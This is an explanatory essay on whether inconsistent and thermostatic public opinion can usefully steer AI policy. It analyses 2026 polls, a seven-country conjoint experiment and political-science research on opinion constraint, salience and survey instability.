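# Can incoherent and thermostatic public opinion steer AI policy in useful directions?

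## What does it mean for public opinion to steer policy?

In practice, public opinion on artificial intelligence (AI) means what people tell pollsters about the technology and what they do about it as voters. It is one of several pressures on AI policy, along with those from companies, experts, courts and rival governments. Political scientists have argued for decades about how far opinion can guide government, given that most people follow politics only loosely. AI is a hard case because the technology changes quickly, few people have reason to know which rules already apply to it, and the answers people give in surveys often seem inconsistent.

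In late September 2026, 64% of US adults said that AI was developing too fast, according to *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), a poll by the Associated Press news agency and the research organisation NORC. About half of the same sample called promoting technological innovation a very or extremely important aim for the government, as Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported. If "about half" is 50%, at least 14% of adults hold both views (64 + 50 − 100), and 32% would if the two answers were unrelated. The views can be consistent, since someone can want new medicines from AI and also want the companies to stop racing one another. But the poll doesn't measure how much innovation these people would give up for a slower pace, which legislators have to decide when they write a law.

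Public opinion steers policy if the government would have acted differently had the public wanted something else. This doesn't require the government to obey the public. Edmund Burke, who represented Bristol in the British Parliament from 1774 to 1780, held that a representative should seek his constituents' advice without treating it as an instruction. According to Soroka and Wlezien's *Degrees of Democracy*, he rarely visited the city, neglected its merchants' concerns, and withdrew in 1780 with no chance of re-election. Bristol's voters ended his time as their member without drafting any laws themselves.

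### What people want, and how much it matters to them

Most poll questions about regulation measure a relative preference, which is whether a person wants more or less of a policy than there is now. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March 2026, and 65% said that the government had done too little to regulate AI. The other options were "too much" and "about the right amount", so every answer depends on what the respondent thinks the government has already done.

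An absolute preference is the level of policy a person wants, whatever the present level. For example, a voter might want an outside laboratory to test every very powerful AI model before its release, and want the government to go no further. The 65% can include that voter, others who would ban such models, and many who have never thought about a level. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, thought it would "border on the absurd" to suppose that people have a specific figure for defence spending in mind, though some want more spending than others.

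Whether one person's opinions fit together is a separate matter. Converse (1964), in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, called this fit "constraint" and defined it as how well an observer who knows one of a person's attitudes can predict the rest. In Converse's example, someone who opposes expanding Social Security probably also opposes nationalising industries and steeply progressive income taxes. Little of this constraint comes from strict logic. People mostly learn "what goes with what" from political leaders and thinkers, who present opinions in packages.

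An opinion also has to matter to the person who holds it before it can put pressure on a politician. Salience is the weight people give an issue when they judge politicians or vote. Wlezien (2003) sets this out in *On the Salience of Political Issues* with a standard model of voting. The voter takes the distance between her own position and the politician's on each issue, multiplies it by the issue's weight, and adds up the results. Her weights sum to one. If she gives the economy a weight of 0.5 and AI a weight of 0.02, a one-point disagreement on the economy reduces her support for a politician by 0.5, while an eight-point disagreement on AI reduces it by only 0.16.

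Pollsters usually try to measure salience by asking people to name the "most important problem" facing the country. Wlezien objects that this question mixes how important an issue is with how badly things are going. AI could rise in these polls because people care more about it, because its pace has begun to alarm them, or just because the economy has improved and fewer people name that instead.

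Policy is responsive when it changes in the same direction as public opinion, and congruent when it matches what the majority wants on an issue. A state that goes from no AI rules to a weak disclosure law after its voters grow more worried has been responsive, even if most of them wanted far more. A policy can also match the majority by luck. Policy is often not congruent. Matsusaka (2025) found that US state legislators voted with majority opinion 66% of the time, and cites earlier studies in which specific policies matched the majority only about half the time. Responsiveness is harder to prove. *In a democracy, the people are supposed to get what they want* raises the possibility that a third factor, such as an elite faction with power over the parties and the news, causes both the policy and the public's support for it.

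The distinction between the direction of policy and its design is also important for AI. Direction is whether policy becomes stricter or looser, as in "regulate AI more." Design is the content of the rules, including whether they cover a university laboratory as well as a company with a billion users, who runs the required tests, which results count as dangerous, and what the penalty is for skipping a test. Nearly everything in the polls quoted so far concerns direction.

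### How opinion reaches policy

*Dynamic Representation* (Stimson, MacKuen and Erikson, 1995) describes two ways elections can make policy respond to public opinion. Voters can replace politicians with others who make different policy. Or politicians can judge how current opinion will affect them at the next election and change policy before voters replace them, which the paper calls rational anticipation. Anticipation can work between elections and on officials who never lose a seat, but only if the threat of losing is believable. On AI, that threat was unclear in autumn 2026. AP-NORC found that 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more on the subject, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% thought neither party would do a good job. Voters who want stricter rules and see no difference between the parties can punish an incumbent, but they have no obvious alternative to support.

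In some American states, residents who collect enough signatures can force a referendum on whether to uphold or repeal a law the legislature has passed. Matsusaka (2024), an earlier version of the congruence study, used referendums on 32 laws in nine states to compare 4,094 legislators' votes on those laws with majority opinion in their districts. These referendums give people real power over whether a law stands but very little over what it says, because they can only vote yes or no on a text that somebody else wrote.

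Public opinion can also block policy. Legislators drop a proposal, or never introduce it, because they expect voters to hate it. A bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits might fail this way without a recorded vote, which also makes this route hard to study. Blocking requires less of the public than the other routes do, since people only need to recognise something they dislike. But it preserves the status quo, which for a new technology usually means few rules. The public might stop a data centre this way, but it could not get a testing standard written.

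The routes open to the public depend on who makes the rules. In the United States, Congress can legislate for the whole country and override state law. The president directs the federal agencies and can act through executive orders, government purchasing and export controls. States pass their own statutes, and cities and counties control land use, which gives them a say over data centres. There is no national referendum. In the European Union, the Commission proposes laws, the elected Parliament and the Council of national governments amend and adopt them, and the Commission and national authorities share the enforcement. In Britain, a government with a majority in the House of Commons can usually pass the laws it wants, and governments have so far left most oversight of AI to existing regulators, such as those for data protection and medicines. Americans on all sides of a dispute over AI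 therefore have more institutions they can try to influence than Britons do.

### Incoherent opinion and thermostatic opinion

People who doubt that the public can guide AI policy tend to treat two separate complaints as one. One is that opinion is incoherent, meaning that people want things no government can supply together. Converse's example is the budget: a government can't raise spending, cut revenue and improve its balance all at once, yet Americans who favoured more welfare services in Converse's day tended to be more insistent on cutting taxes. The other complaint is that opinion is thermostatic, meaning that demand for more of a policy falls as the policy increases and rises as it is cut. Soroka and Wlezien compare the public to a thermostat and policymakers to a furnace. When the room is colder than people like, they signal for heat, and the signal weakens as the room warms.

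A single survey with enough questions can expose incoherence, but to detect thermostatic opinion, pollsters have to repeat the same question as policy changes. A coherent person will give thermostatic answers too. For example, a voter who wants outside testing of powerful models and nothing else will say there is "too little" regulation before a testing law passes and that the amount is "about right" afterwards, even though the policy she wants hasn't changed.

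Incoherent opinion can be a poor guide to policy because legislators who try to satisfy every demand may tell one agency both to speed AI products to market and to hold them back until they are safe, without saying which duty takes priority when they conflict. Less obviously, if one majority supports a slower pace and another supports more innovation, a politician can cite whichever one supports a decision he has already made, using public opinion to justify the decision rather than to guide it.

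But much of what looks incoherent is a trade-off that pollsters usually haven't asked people to make. When Fox News asked registered voters in May 2026 to weigh AI innovation against protecting the public, they put protecting the public first (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). Legislators can use this ranking, even if it doesn't show how much innovation voters would give up.

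Other opinions that seem inconsistent are compatible. For example, people can want AI regulated and still doubt everyone who offers to regulate it. Dreksler, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*, say that many people hold mixed or even inconsistent views, and point out that the American and British publics support regulating AI while trusting neither companies nor governments to do it well alone.

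Some real inconsistency probably comes from inattention. Converse recounts an experiment in which McGuire scattered logically connected statements through a long questionnaire for students without mentioning the connection. When the students filled it in again a week later, their answers contradicted one another significantly less, apparently just from having encountered the related ideas close together. The result applies only partly to AI, because McGuire's statements came from syllogisms, where logic determines the right answer, and no similar rule determines the right balance between speed and caution.

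Thermostatic opinion causes trouble when governments treat a weaker demand for more regulation as a demand for less. Suppose a government passes a strict AI law, and the share of people wanting more regulation then falls from 65% to 45%. The government concludes that the public has turned against the law and repeals it. Demand rises again, the government passes another law, and the cycle repeats. Companies that had twice hired and dismissed compliance staff would have good reason to put off complying with a third law.

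The falling number is useful if it is read correctly, because a public that answered "too little" every year, whatever happened, would give legislators no sign of when to stop. Soroka and Wlezien argue that a working democracy ought to behave this way, for a reason Wlezien gave in 1995. If people did not notice and react to what government does, politicians would have little incentive to give them what they want. This depends on people finding out what the government has done. Wlezien expected the reaction only where policy is clearly defined and salient, and an annual defence budget meets that condition much more easily than rules for AI developers.

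### What would count as useful

People disagree too deeply about AI for anyone to judge the public's influence by whether it leads to the correct policy. Some expect a catastrophe within years, while others think the main danger is that needless caution will deprive the world of medicines and economic growth. Both camps could still accept three tests of that influence.

One test of a policy's direction is whether citizens would endorse it if they were informed, meaning that they had heard the main arguments and the likely drawbacks rather than giving a pollster a ten-second answer. The test covers only direction because no reasonable amount of briefing would equip most people to draft technical standards. It can be abused by defining an informed citizen as one who agrees with the speaker, so it is meaningful only if advocates on both sides help prepare the briefing.

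A rule is useful if it reduces a real harm at an acceptable cost. A law can please voters without doing this, for example by banning something no company was doing or requiring a label nobody reads. Supporters of a pause and supporters of faster development will disagree widely about how large the harms are, but once a rule has been in force for a while, both can check whether the thing it targets became rarer and how much compliance cost. Those facts don't exist for harms that haven't happened yet, such as people losing control of a very capable system, so the two sides can only argue about whether the rule plausibly makes the harm less likely.

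The policy must be consistent enough for officials to carry it out and for it to last. Incoherent demands make it harder to carry out, and misreading thermostatic swings in opinion makes it less likely to last. Because the technology changes within months, even a lasting policy will need revision, but the revisions should follow from what regulators have learned rather than from the latest poll. Ignoring the public doesn't make policy durable either. Dreksler and colleagues warn that AI governance that takes no account of what people think risks losing legitimacy and effectiveness.

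A rule can easily pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose well-briefed citizens would back outside testing of powerful models, and a legislature responds with a law that lets each company choose its own tester and sets no penalty. The law follows the direction people wanted but does nothing to reduce the harm. Or a standards body might write a security requirement that almost no voters hear of but that prevents real damage for years. That would be good policy, but public opinion would not have influenced it.

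## What does the public say it wants on AI, and do the answers conflict?

The main national polls of autumn 2026 agree that most Americans think AI is developing too fast and want tighter rules for it. In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults, conducted from 24 to 28 September, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow, Fortune reported. AP-NORC drew its respondents from a panel that NORC recruits by random sampling, whereas many pollsters rely on people who volunteer for online surveys.

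AP-NORC also asked how important certain goals should be in the government's approach to AI. About eight in ten adults said that keeping AI under human control was extremely or very important, and about as many said the same of protecting American workers. Majorities also gave that rating to limiting environmental harm and growing the economy. About half gave it to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China. People rated each goal separately, so they didn't have to choose between them.

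Reuters and the polling company Ipsos surveyed registered voters over six days ending on 5 October. According to International Business Times' *Most U.S. Voters Want Stricter AI Rules* (2026), 57% said the Trump administration had not taken AI's risks seriously enough, or at all, and 54% said the same of Congress. Among Democrats, 80% supported stricter regulation, as did 61% of Republicans. AI also topped a list of threats to American workers, with 84% of voters calling it one, ahead of competition from foreign workers (74%), large corporations (73%) and illegal immigration (60%). A Taiwanese account of the same poll, 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026), adds that 62% worried about AI getting out of control and endangering humanity's future.

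Few pollsters mention the possible downsides of safety measures. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, did so and found that 86% of adults favoured making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", while 9% were opposed. When asked to choose among four options for the pace of American AI companies, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety.

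A Politico poll published in mid-September was less favourable to a slowdown. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) quotes its main finding that 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind other countries to reduce that risk. Support for a slower pace seems to shrink from a large majority to about half when the question mentions falling behind.

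### How the wording changes the answer

Pollsters can change these numbers a lot without misleading anyone, for example through their choice of which answers to offer. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a February 2026 survey that let people say they were not sure. In that survey, 63% said too quickly, 19% about the right pace, 2% too slowly and 16% not sure. AP-NORC's three answers add up to 99%, so its figures include almost no undecided people. About the same share said "too fast" as in Pew's survey, but eight points more said "about right" and six points more said "too slow". The surveys were seven months apart and used different samples, so I wouldn't rely heavily on the comparison.

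If the comparison holds, people without a view tend to choose "about right" or "too slow" when a poll doesn't let them say they have no view, and the majority for "too fast" doesn't depend on them.

Questions that sound alike can also measure different things. In March, the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 51% of Americans thought AI was developing faster than they had expected, while 38% said it was going about as fast as expected. This question measures surprise, and someone delighted by AI's pace could also say it was faster than expected.

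People also tend to agree with statements in polls, especially ones that sound reasonable and ask nothing of them, a habit survey researchers call acquiescence. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, a group that favours regulation, surveyed 1,007 likely voters from opt-in online panels. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 86% agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch, 84% that Congress should make sure someone deals with the risk of losing control, and 82% that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they control it. When the same voters had to choose between a form of oversight and a lighter alternative, 62% to 78% chose oversight. When they could support or oppose a single proposal, such as safety testing before release, 59% to 71% supported it.

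Some of that drop probably comes from acquiescence, but the subject changed along with the format, and an off switch may be more popular than a testing regime. A cleaner test would give half the sample the opposite statement, that companies should be free to build such systems before they can control them, and see how many agreed. People don't agree with every statement. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 59.4% agreed that using AI in science and technology will cross boundaries that should not be crossed, but only 39.7% agreed that it will let people control nature in ways they shouldn't.

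A question that states no downsides has a similar effect. The Bullfinch Group's *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), which the advocacy group Demand Progress published, asked whether AI companies should have to prove their systems safe before releasing them. It is hard to think of a reason to say no, because the question doesn't mention who would judge the proof, how long that would take, or what the public would go without in the meantime.

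Mentioning a downside doesn't always reduce support, as Quinnipiac's 86% shows. In the 2025 Axios Harris 100 Poll, 77% likewise wanted companies to get AI right even if progress was slower, and 23% preferred rapid advances, according to The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025). But most Americans already think AI is moving too fast, so for them slower development is a benefit. Politico's respondents were given a downside that many of them minded, which is probably why they split. None of these questions described the downside as a loss of money or a medicine that arrives two years late.

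Support for a policy depends just as much on the alternative offered. The AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between pairs of approaches to the most advanced AI. A temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, lasting until research proves them safe, beat no regulation by 63% to 17%. Mandatory safety standards beat the ban by 66% to 21% and no regulation by 78% to 8%. An advocate of a ban could cite the 63% and an opponent the 21%, but the three results give a consistent ranking for the sample as a whole, with standards first, a ban second and no regulation last.

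This makes support for a single proposal hard to interpret. Common Dreams reported that more than two-thirds of voters in a Data for Progress poll agreed with a proposal in Congress to pause advanced AI development until guardrails exist and to ban superintelligence outright. Those voters may have wanted a pause specifically, or they may have wanted something stricter than the present rules and agreed to the option the pollster offered.

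Polls on data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI, show how far the alternatives can move an answer.

| Pollster | What people had to answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026 | Support or oppose new data centres in their area | 21% support, 49% oppose, 30% neither |
| UMass Poll, September 2026 | Support or oppose an AI data centre in their community | 11% support, 65% oppose, about a quarter neither |
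| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | A local data centre with no AI rules, or none at all | 21% allow, 57% ban |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | A local data centre with AI guardrails, or none at all | 47% allow, 38% ban |

The first two results are six months apart, so opinion may have hardened between them. The last two come from the same voters in the same survey, and support for a ban fell by 19 points when the alternative included guardrails covering safety, security, transparency and retraining for workers. In the UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026), opponents mentioned distrust of AI, but also natural resources, disruption to local land and higher utility bills, which those guardrails would not address. Some of the 47% might change their minds if their water bills rose.

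The AI Policy Institute interprets one of its results too generously. It says that most Democrats and Republicans accept a data centre with guardrails (72% in one party and 76% in the other).

Those figures come from a choice between a data centre with guardrails and one without, so voters could not choose to have no data centre. When that option was available, only 47% of the sample chose the data centre.

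Groups with a stake in the debate also tend to ask different questions. *Americans want to feel in control of AI*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favours faster technological progress, reports that 42% of voters expect AI to be more helpful in the future and 39% more harmful. The AI Policy Institute asked about feelings, and found 56% more concerned about AI and 18% more excited. Both results could be true of the same people, just as a patient can expect an operation to help her and still be more worried than excited about it.

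Pollsters with no side in the debate got answers closer to the pessimistic end of the range. In an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters in February and March 2026, 57% thought AI's costs were greater than its benefits, and 34% thought the benefits were greater (The Washington Times, 2026). In Quinnipiac's September poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, and 34% expected more good than harm. Both pollsters asked about the overall balance, much as the Foundation for American Innovation did, so its near-tie looks like the outlier.

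Results for smaller groups are even less reliable. AP-NORC found people under 30 more concerned than people over 60. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, concern rose with age, from 41% of voters under 35 to 73% of those 65 and older. The questions and samples differ, and a politician trying to learn which age group worries more about AI could find a poll supporting either answer.

### An experiment in seven countries

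In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) tried to avoid some of these problems with a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between proposals whose features vary at random. The survey company Dynata ran it in December 2025 with 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. The sample included at least 2,000 people from each country, with quotas for age, gender and education.

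The proposals varied on three attributes: whether they aimed to make people safer from AI harms or to strengthen innovation in AI, whether government authorities or technology firms would develop them, and whether they would regulate AI at the national or international level. That makes eight possible proposals. Each person compared nine pairs, three each for AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. Before comparing the pairs for each domain, they read a short text on the benefits and risks of AI in that domain. For each pair, they chose the proposal they preferred and rated both from 1 to 7.

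If someone prefers a national safety rule from the government to an international innovation rule from technology firms, we can't tell from that one choice which feature decided it. But with 128,151 pairs of proposals and randomly assigned features, the researchers can calculate how often people chose proposals that aimed at safety, whatever else those proposals contained. They call this share the marginal mean. People always chose one of two proposals, so a feature that made no difference would have a marginal mean of 50%.

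Respondents favored safety over innovation by 12 percentage points, or roughly 56% to 44%. They favored government over technology firms, and international rules over national ones, by only about 3 points each. Even the less popular features got average ratings above the midpoint of the scale, so people who didn't get their preference on one feature mostly still supported having a regulation.

The 12 points understate how often safety won a direct contest, because in about 43% of the pairs both proposals had the same objective and safety could not decide the choice. Without those pairs, safety won about 60% of the contests against innovation ((56 − 0.43 × 50) ÷ 0.57). That is still far less lopsided than an ordinary poll. *Trump and AI* (2026), an online survey of 1,007 American likely voters, asked in September which they prioritised on AI, and 76% picked safety while 12% picked innovation.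 The samples differ, and the conjoint respondents also had other features to consider. Apparently, many people who pick the word "safety" when they see it alone will choose a proposal that doesn't prioritise it if they like something else in the proposal.

The preference for safety was about equally strong for AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. The other two preferences varied more across these domains. People favoured government over firms for policing and warfare, but had no clear preference between them for the workplace. The preference for international rules was strongest for warfare. Preferences also differed by country.

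| Country | Safety or innovation | Government or technology firms | National or international |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Safety | Firms, slightly | International |
| China | Leans to safety, not statistically significant | Government | National |
| Germany | Safety, strongly | Government | International |
| India | Safety, weakly | No clear preference | International |
| South Africa | Safety | No clear preference | International |
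| United Kingdom | Safety, strongly | Government | International |
| United States | Safety, strongly | Government | No clear preference |

In the weighted analysis, the preference for safety falls just short of statistical significance in both China and India. In China, a gap as large as the one observed would turn up about 7% of the time even if people had no preference, and the usual cut-off is 5%. Few Indians with little education took part, so the researchers gave those who did extra weight, and one person could count for as much as 17 average respondents. Without the weights, the preference is significant in both countries.

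Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India may value technology-driven growth more, and that Brazilians and South Africans may be more open to private rules because their states are less equipped to govern complex technologies. These explanations are plausible, but the experiment didn't test them. The American result matters most for the argument about China, because Americans were among the keenest on safety but had no clear preference for pursuing it with other countries.

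People who saw AI as risky or unpredictable, or who expected it to affect them badly, preferred safety more strongly. Being on the political left or right made no difference. Highly educated professionals with high incomes leaned less towards safety and more towards government than others did, though the researchers had not planned that comparison in advance.

### Do hypothetical proposals make opinion look tidier than it is?

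A sceptic can object that the experiment's design produced the order in the answers. Respondents had to choose and could not answer "I don't know". They saw three clear features with two options each, whereas a real bill has dozens of clauses, a price and a sponsor from one of the parties. The averages can also hide a lot of guessing. If one person in five always chose safety and the other four chose at random, respondents would choose safety over innovation 60% of the time (20% + half of 80%), which is close to the actual result.

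Lundgren and Tallberg answer part of this well. They worded the options in parallel and showed people both benefits and risks first, so that "innovation" would not be just an abstract word next to a vivid danger. They also set a demanding attention check, which told people to ignore a question about their news sources and tick only "Radio" and "TikTok". About 61% passed, and their preferences were, if anything, slightly stronger, as one would expect if careless answers were adding noise to a real preference. Because the researchers used invented proposals, they could also separate the effects of individual features, which is impossible with a real bill that people may like or dislike because of who wrote it.

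Their checks on question order support the safety result but weaken the finding that people prefer government to firms. The preference for safety was about the same whether a domain came first, second or third. The preference for government was 4 points stronger in the second domain people saw, and about 3 points stronger in the third, than in the first. Since the average gap was only about 3 points, people must have had hardly any preference for government at the start. They may have formed one as they answered, or got into a habit of choosing government.

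The experiment is good evidence that the public as a whole leans towards safety, but much weaker evidence about who the public wants to write the rules. It can't show how many individuals have a settled view, because that requires interviewing the same people repeatedly. It also can't show whether the public would still lean towards safety after a campaign in which one party called the bill a gift to China.

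### Which contradictions are real?

Some of the public's answers about AI conflict because no consistent view could produce both. Others only seem to conflict, because the government could do both things people ask for. Still others conflict only once someone mentions a limit the pollster left out.

The conjoint experiment gives the clearest case of real inconsistency. People chose the first proposal on the screen 55.8% of the time and the second 44.2%. The features were assigned at random, so the first proposal was no better on average, and opinions about AI can't explain the difference. This order effect is almost as large as the gap between safety and innovation. Random assignment keeps it from distorting the comparison between features, but it could distort an ordinary poll that always lists its answers in the same order.

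Inconsistency about policy itself is harder to prove, because pollsters usually publish totals for each question rather than each person's combination of answers. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 82% said companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can control it, and 66% preferred mandatory standards to a temporary ban on anything more powerful than today's systems. At least 48% must have given both answers (82 + 66 − 100). Those answers are hard to defend together for a voter who expects the very next models to be smarter than humans, but not for one who thinks such models are some way off or expects the standards to require proof of control.

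Wanting to use AI and wanting to restrict it are compatible. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 72% of American adults have used at least one major AI tool. Fewer than one in ten would let AI decide on its own who gets a job, a loan, a college place or parole, or which patient is treated first. So for each of these decisions, at least 62% of adults have used AI but would not let it decide alone. Stephanie Stewart, a Utah science teacher whom the Associated Press interviewed about its poll, uses AI to create assignments and also wants the government to protect children from it. A legislature could satisfy her by regulating what companies may offer to children without restricting lesson-planning software.

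AP-NORC didn't ask people to choose between slowing AI down and staying ahead of China. They could say that AI was moving too fast and, separately, that competing with China was very important. People can sincerely give both answers, but a government that slows its own companies may reduce their lead, and the poll didn't measure how much of that lead people would give up. Politico's pollsters asked about the two together, and the public split.

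Even that split doesn't prove that anyone is confused. If about half of Politico's respondents rejected a slowdown, at least 13% of the sample did so while seeing a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity (63 + 50 − 100). They may believe that China would build the same systems anyway, so an American slowdown would not reduce the danger and would give the United States less say over it. That belief about China's behaviour could change. Even someone who holds it might well accept a slowdown that both countries had agreed to and could check, which is a different choice from slowing down and potentially falling behind.

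## Do people hold real opinions on AI policy?

About half of Politico's respondents would not accept an AI slowdown that might let other countries get ahead. If most of them would give the same answer next spring, a large part of the public objects to such a slowdown. If many would give the opposite answer, the poll mainly shows how people react to a sentence about falling behind. One poll can't distinguish these cases, because it gives the same weight to someone who has followed AI for years and someone who has never thought about it. Political scientists use the term "non-attitude" for an answer made up on the spot with no settled opinion behind it, and they have argued since the 1960s about how common such answers are.

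### Converse's evidence that many people guess

Converse first measured constraint, or how well people's opinions fit together. In 1958, researchers asked candidates for Congress and a cross-section of American voters similar questions about jobs, schools, housing, race and foreign policy. For each pair of questions, Converse calculated a coefficient that is 0 when the answers are unrelated and 1 or −1 when one predicts the other perfectly. The table gives the average coefficient, ignoring signs.

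| Pair of opinions | Candidates for Congress | Voters |
|---|---|---|
| Two domestic issues | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| Two foreign issues | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| One domestic and one foreign issue | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| An issue and party preference | 0.39 | 0.11 |

Sometimes the pattern among voters was even the reverse of the pattern among candidates. Candidates who favoured federal aid to schools also tended to favour involvement abroad (0.35), but voters who favoured the aid tended slightly to oppose involvement abroad (−0.17).

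People can hold real opinions even when constraint is low. A voter might combine views that no party combines, for reasons that make sense to her, and hold them for decades. Lauderdale and colleagues call this part of opinion idiosyncratic and separate it from instability, the part that changes when a pollster asks again. Researchers have to interview the same people more than once to tell the two apart.

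Converse had interviews of this kind, in which the same Americans answered the same questions over four years, usually about two years apart. On a typical question, about 13 in 20 people took the same side in successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had tossed a coin. Converse thought that about 18 in 20 members of Congress would have stayed on the same side, though he inferred this from their votes on bills, not from repeated interviews.

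Converse found that a person's answer in the first interview predicted their answer in the third about as well as their answer in the second did. This suggests that people weren't simply changing their minds, because their answers would then have drifted further from the original ones over time. For example, if a random 35% of people switched sides every two years, 65% would be on their original side after two years, but only 54.5% after four (0.65² who never moved, plus 0.35² who moved and came back).

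Only two simple explanations fitted this pattern. One was that some people deliberately changed sides at every interview, which Converse dismissed as nonsense. The other, his "black and white" model, was that some people have a fixed opinion and everyone else answers at random, so neither group's answers depend on how much time has passed.

We can use the model to estimate how many people were guessing. Let *s* be the share of people with fixed opinions, and suppose everyone else tosses a coin between two sides each time they are asked. Everyone with a fixed opinion gives the same answer twice, and so does half of the rest, so the share who repeat their answer is *s* + (1 − *s*)/2. If that share is 0.65, or 13 in 20, then *s* is 0.30. Under this model, 30% of people had an opinion and 70% were guessing.

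The model almost perfectly fitted one question, about whether the government or private companies should handle things like housing and electric power. Converse estimated that less than 20% of the electorate held a real opinion on it. He had picked this question because it seemed most likely to fit, so it is the model's best case. The other questions fitted somewhat worse, probably because a few people really had changed their minds.

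Converse thought that different people follow different issues, and he called the people who care about an issue its "issue public". People who brought up a subject without prompting gave answers on it that were almost as stable as their party loyalty. Opinions were also firmer when a question was about jobs or a visible group of people. For example, the coefficient between voters' answers on school desegregation and their answers on fair treatment for Black Americans in jobs and housing was 0.57, higher than for any pair of issues included in the table. Answers were less stable on remote subjects, such as how to conduct foreign policy.

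Converse also cites Prothro and Grigg's finding that Americans widely agreed on general principles of freedom and tolerance, but that this agreement broke down when they were asked about specific cases. He thought that people sincerely held both opinions and did not see that the case fell under the principle. Someone could likewise believe that humans must keep control of AI and have no view on whether developers need a licence.

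### Are people undecided, or are the questions bad?

Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, argued that most people have too many opinions on an issue rather than none. They hold a mix of "considerations", meaning reasons to favour one side or the other. When a pollster asks a question, they answer from the few that come to mind. They may answer differently six months later because they happen to think of different ones.

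Zaller and Feldman looked at Americans who had answered the same questions in January and June 1980. When asked whether to cooperate with the Soviet Union or be tougher on it, about half gave the same answer both times, and about 30% would have done so by chance. Only 13% switched sides. Most who changed their answer moved into or out of the middle, or became sure or unsure.

They also drew on the political scientist Jennifer Hochschild's long interviews about equality. One interviewee, Vincent Sartori, couldn't decide whether the government should guarantee everyone an income. He thought most rich people didn't deserve their money, but "welfare cheats" who refused to work made him angry. Under Converse's model, Sartori would count as a guesser if he changed his answer, even though he had clearly thought about the question.

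Suppose a nurse has ten considerations about AI rules. Six favour strict rules (she has seen a chatbot give a patient dangerous advice, for example) and four count against them (software has cut her paperwork). If she answers from whichever one happens to come to mind, she will support strict rules in 60% of interviews. Across two interviews, she will give the same answer only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), barely more than the 50% expected from tossing a coin. Yet she does lean towards strict rules, and a researcher who interviewed her enough times would see this.

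If Zaller and Feldman are right, earlier questions in a survey can change the answers to later ones. They cite research in which answers about abortion depended on whether the preceding questions concerned religion or women's rights. A pollster who asked about faked videos before asking about AI rules would probably find more support for the rules than one who asked about new medicines first. Neither result would be false, but each would show only some of what people think. The theory doesn't cover every opinion, and Zaller later wrote that his 1992 model of how political leaders shape opinion had overlooked some attitudes that are harder to shape.

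Other researchers think that people's answers are unstable mostly because of the questions. A person with a firm view can still answer a vague question differently on different days, because she reads it differently or can't decide whether she "somewhat" or "strongly" agrees. In *The Strength of Issues*, Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008) averaged each person's answers to many questions on the same subject, so that errors in opposite directions would roughly cancel. After averaging, most people had stable opinions on broad subjects such as economic policy. The opinions of people who knew a lot about politics were only slightly more stable than those of people who knew little.

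Later work partly supports this view. *Static Stability and Evolving Constraint* uses repeated interviews from the 1970s, 1990s and 2010s, and reports stable preferences at every level of political sophistication and more ideological thinking over time. *Measurement error when surveying issue positions* attributes an average of 76% of the variation in answers to people's real positions and 23% to random error.

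Averaging someone's answers to many questions can show that they have a stable view on a broad subject, but legislators vote on particular rules. A person whose average over 25 economic questions is always left of centre may still be guessing on several of them. If researchers averaged twenty questions about AI, they might well find that most people are consistently cautious or consistently relaxed about it, but the averages wouldn't show whether anyone has a settled view on licensing developers.

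### Knowing which party holds which view

Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2019), in *The Importance of Knowing "What Goes with What"*, tested whether bad questions make people's opinions look unstable. If they do, averaging answers to several questions should make almost everyone's opinions look stable. If many people have no firm opinion, averaging should make opinions look more stable among those who do and make little difference for the rest.

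Freeder and colleagues used American and British surveys in which the same people were interviewed at least twice. Respondents gave their own position on each issue and then said where the parties or candidates stood. The researchers counted someone as knowing the parties' positions on an issue if she placed the more left-wing party to the left of the other in both interviews. They also averaged each person's answers to four questions, mostly on economic policy, and compared the averages from the two interviews.

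The two averages had a correlation of 0.34 among people who placed the parties wrongly on all four issues and 0.82 among those who placed them correctly on all four. A correlation of 1 would mean that everyone kept exactly the same position relative to everyone else. Averaging more questions did little to stabilize the answers of people who didn't know where the parties stood, so vague questions can't explain most of their instability.

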